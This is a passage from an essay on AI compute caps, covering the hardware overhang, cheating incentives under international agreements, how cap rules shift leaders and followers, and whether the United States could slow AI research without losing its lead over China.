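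A cap that lasts for years may also slow the growth of the overhang. Calero notes that chipmakers improve by producing in volume, so hardware would improve more slowly if slower AI progress reduced demand for chips. He is not confident of this because it depends on how chip demand and investment respond. The effect should be stronger under a holdings cap, which directly reduces purchases. Under a usage cap, eager customers could keep demand for chips as high as before.

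Calero also thinks a shortage of compute would limit the overhang, since developers would not have idle chips. Even then, a developer could take chips back from customers when the cap ended. The best protection against a rebound is therefore a limit on how fast research compute may grow afterwards. If the illustrative firm could raise its research compute by no more than 10% a month, it would need more than 15 months to get from 150,000 H100-equivalents back to 650,000.

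### Idle chips under an international deal

An agreement between countries could last much longer than a domestic cap, which would give the overhang more time to grow. The AI Futures Project describes the compute that such a deal keeps out of capabilities research as "dry tinder". If the deal collapsed, countries could use all of that compute to speed up research, and a very fast take-off might follow.

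*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) explains why this makes cheating more tempting. Both countries' compute keeps growing while they stop advancing their models, so the longer a country waits before secretly resuming research, the less time it would need to reach the old frontier. On Gan's assumptions about compute and research, a trailing country that would need 12 months if it broke the deal on the first day would need 7 months if it cheated after a year, and about 4 months if it cheated after two. Inspectors would have to become faster every year to keep the same margin. The margin is smallest between countries of similar capability, because the one that cheats has less catching up to do.

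The AI Futures Project's answer, included in Plan A, is "mutually assured compute destruction". Its August 2026 post mentions the idea but doesn't explain how it would work. The name echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction, so presumably each country would be able to destroy the other's AI chips if the deal broke down. Neither could then use its stored-up compute to win a race, and both would need years to rebuild.

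The threat to destroy chips would have to be credible, and hidden chips might escape destruction. A false alarm could also destroy computing that hospitals, businesses and governments depend on. A joint freeze on chip numbers would reduce the danger less drastically, but customers in both countries would go without the extra hardware. The AI Futures Project considers the destruction mechanism less important for a domestic cap, which it expects to be fairly short-lived anyway.

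### Leaders and followers

*Who Can Say No?* points out that a company that slows down alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. A rule that covers every company avoids this, but how it sets each company's limit affects who falls behind. Suppose a competitor has 200,000 H100-equivalents and, like the illustrative firm, gives 65% of them to research.

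| Rule for both companies | Firm's research | Competitor's research | Firm's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 650,000 | 130,000 | 5 to 1 |
| 15% share cap | 150,000 | 30,000 | 5 to 1 |
| Budget of 150,000 each | 150,000 | 130,000 | 1.2 to 1 |

An equal budget lets the competitor catch up. This spreads power more widely, but it also puts more companies near the dangerous frontier, and any one of them could cause an accident or break an agreement. IFP thinks pacing policies should avoid putting more careful companies at a disadvantage, which an equal budget would do if the leader were the more careful one.

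A share cap preserves the companies' relative positions only while their fleets grow at the same rate. A cap on research across the whole field would also limit how far followers could catch up, but someone would have to divide the allowance. Dividing it by past use would reward the companies that had expanded fastest. Equal shares would help the followers, and an auction might give most of the allowance to the company closest to automating its research. Companies would have to agree on a division or accept one from a government, and neither arrangement would cover developers in countries that had not joined.

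### Can the United States slow down alone?

American developers are ahead of their Chinese competitors in both models and chips. The AI Futures Project puts the lead in models at four to eight months, and Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution puts it at six to nine in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. The lead in compute is much larger. Parrack estimates it at about nine to one in Forethought's October 2026 analysis and argues that this is America's real advantage. Wang puts it at about seven to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of the world's AI compute at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about six to one.

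Parrack concludes that America could slow its research without falling behind China. At equal capability, a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. It could therefore match the Chinese company's research with part of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and customers. Even if Chinese and American models became equally good, America could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. If China put half its compute into research and America matched that amount, America would have 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else.

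Slowing down may also delay AI progress less than it seems. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might avoid some of these setbacks. It would also give companies time to improve their security, which matters because a lead is of little use if China can steal the best models as soon as American companies finish them.

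The American developer's compute lead could sustain a mild slowdown for a long time, but a severe one would use up its lead in models. If both companies initially gave 65% of their compute to research, capping the American developer's share at 15% would turn its 3.5-fold advantage in research compute into a slight disadvantage, about 0.8 to 1. It would need a share of about 19% to match its counterpart. Parrack also suggests using twice as much compute for research as China does, which would require about 37%. By the earlier rule of thumb, a cut from 65% to 37% would slow automated research only about 1.5-fold.

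Parrack considers three ways in which the argument might fail:

- **China pools its compute and America cannot.** CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether China can give one developer enough chips to match the American leaders. This is a serious problem for a tight cap. RAND's shares and Parrack's ratio imply that China had roughly 1.7 to 2.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, at least about as many as OpenAI. If half of them went to one research programme, it would have about six to eight times the illustrative firm's 150,000. However, CSIS also expects that by 2030 a single frontier model will need millions of chips, which would make China's overall shortage harder to overcome.
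- **Export controls fail.** America's compute lead depends partly on keeping advanced chips out of China. In the worst case that IFP modelled for unrestricted H200 exports, the lead fell to 1.2 to 1, which would leave almost nothing to spend on a slowdown. IFP wants tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment partly so that the United States has more time to manage automated research.
- **America accidentally loses its lead.** Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, argues that a freeze would hand the advantage to Beijing. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who warns that a country that falls behind may never catch up, because better AI builds better AI.

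Brose's warning is the hardest to answer because it is strongest if automated research speeds itself up, the same scenario that makes people want a cap. In that scenario, a small Chinese lead could grow even while America had more chips. Suppose China were three months ahead and America's extra compute made its research 1.9 times as fast as China's. If both sides' models were equally useful for research, America would catch up in a little over three months. But if China's better models made its research more than 1.9 times as productive, the gap would widen.

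The AI Futures Project replies that China would need about a year to catch up, so the United States could speed up again before China took the lead. This plan needs good intelligence about Chinese progress and a government willing to change course in time. It also works much better with a usage cap, because American companies would still have their chips. The large overhang makes ending a usage cap dangerous, but it would also be insurance against a rival. If a moratorium had stopped new data centres from being built, speeding up could take years.

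How long America can wait also depends on what it hopes to achieve. Amodei opposes stopping AI development, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead. He would pause research as soon as possible to show China that America was serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.
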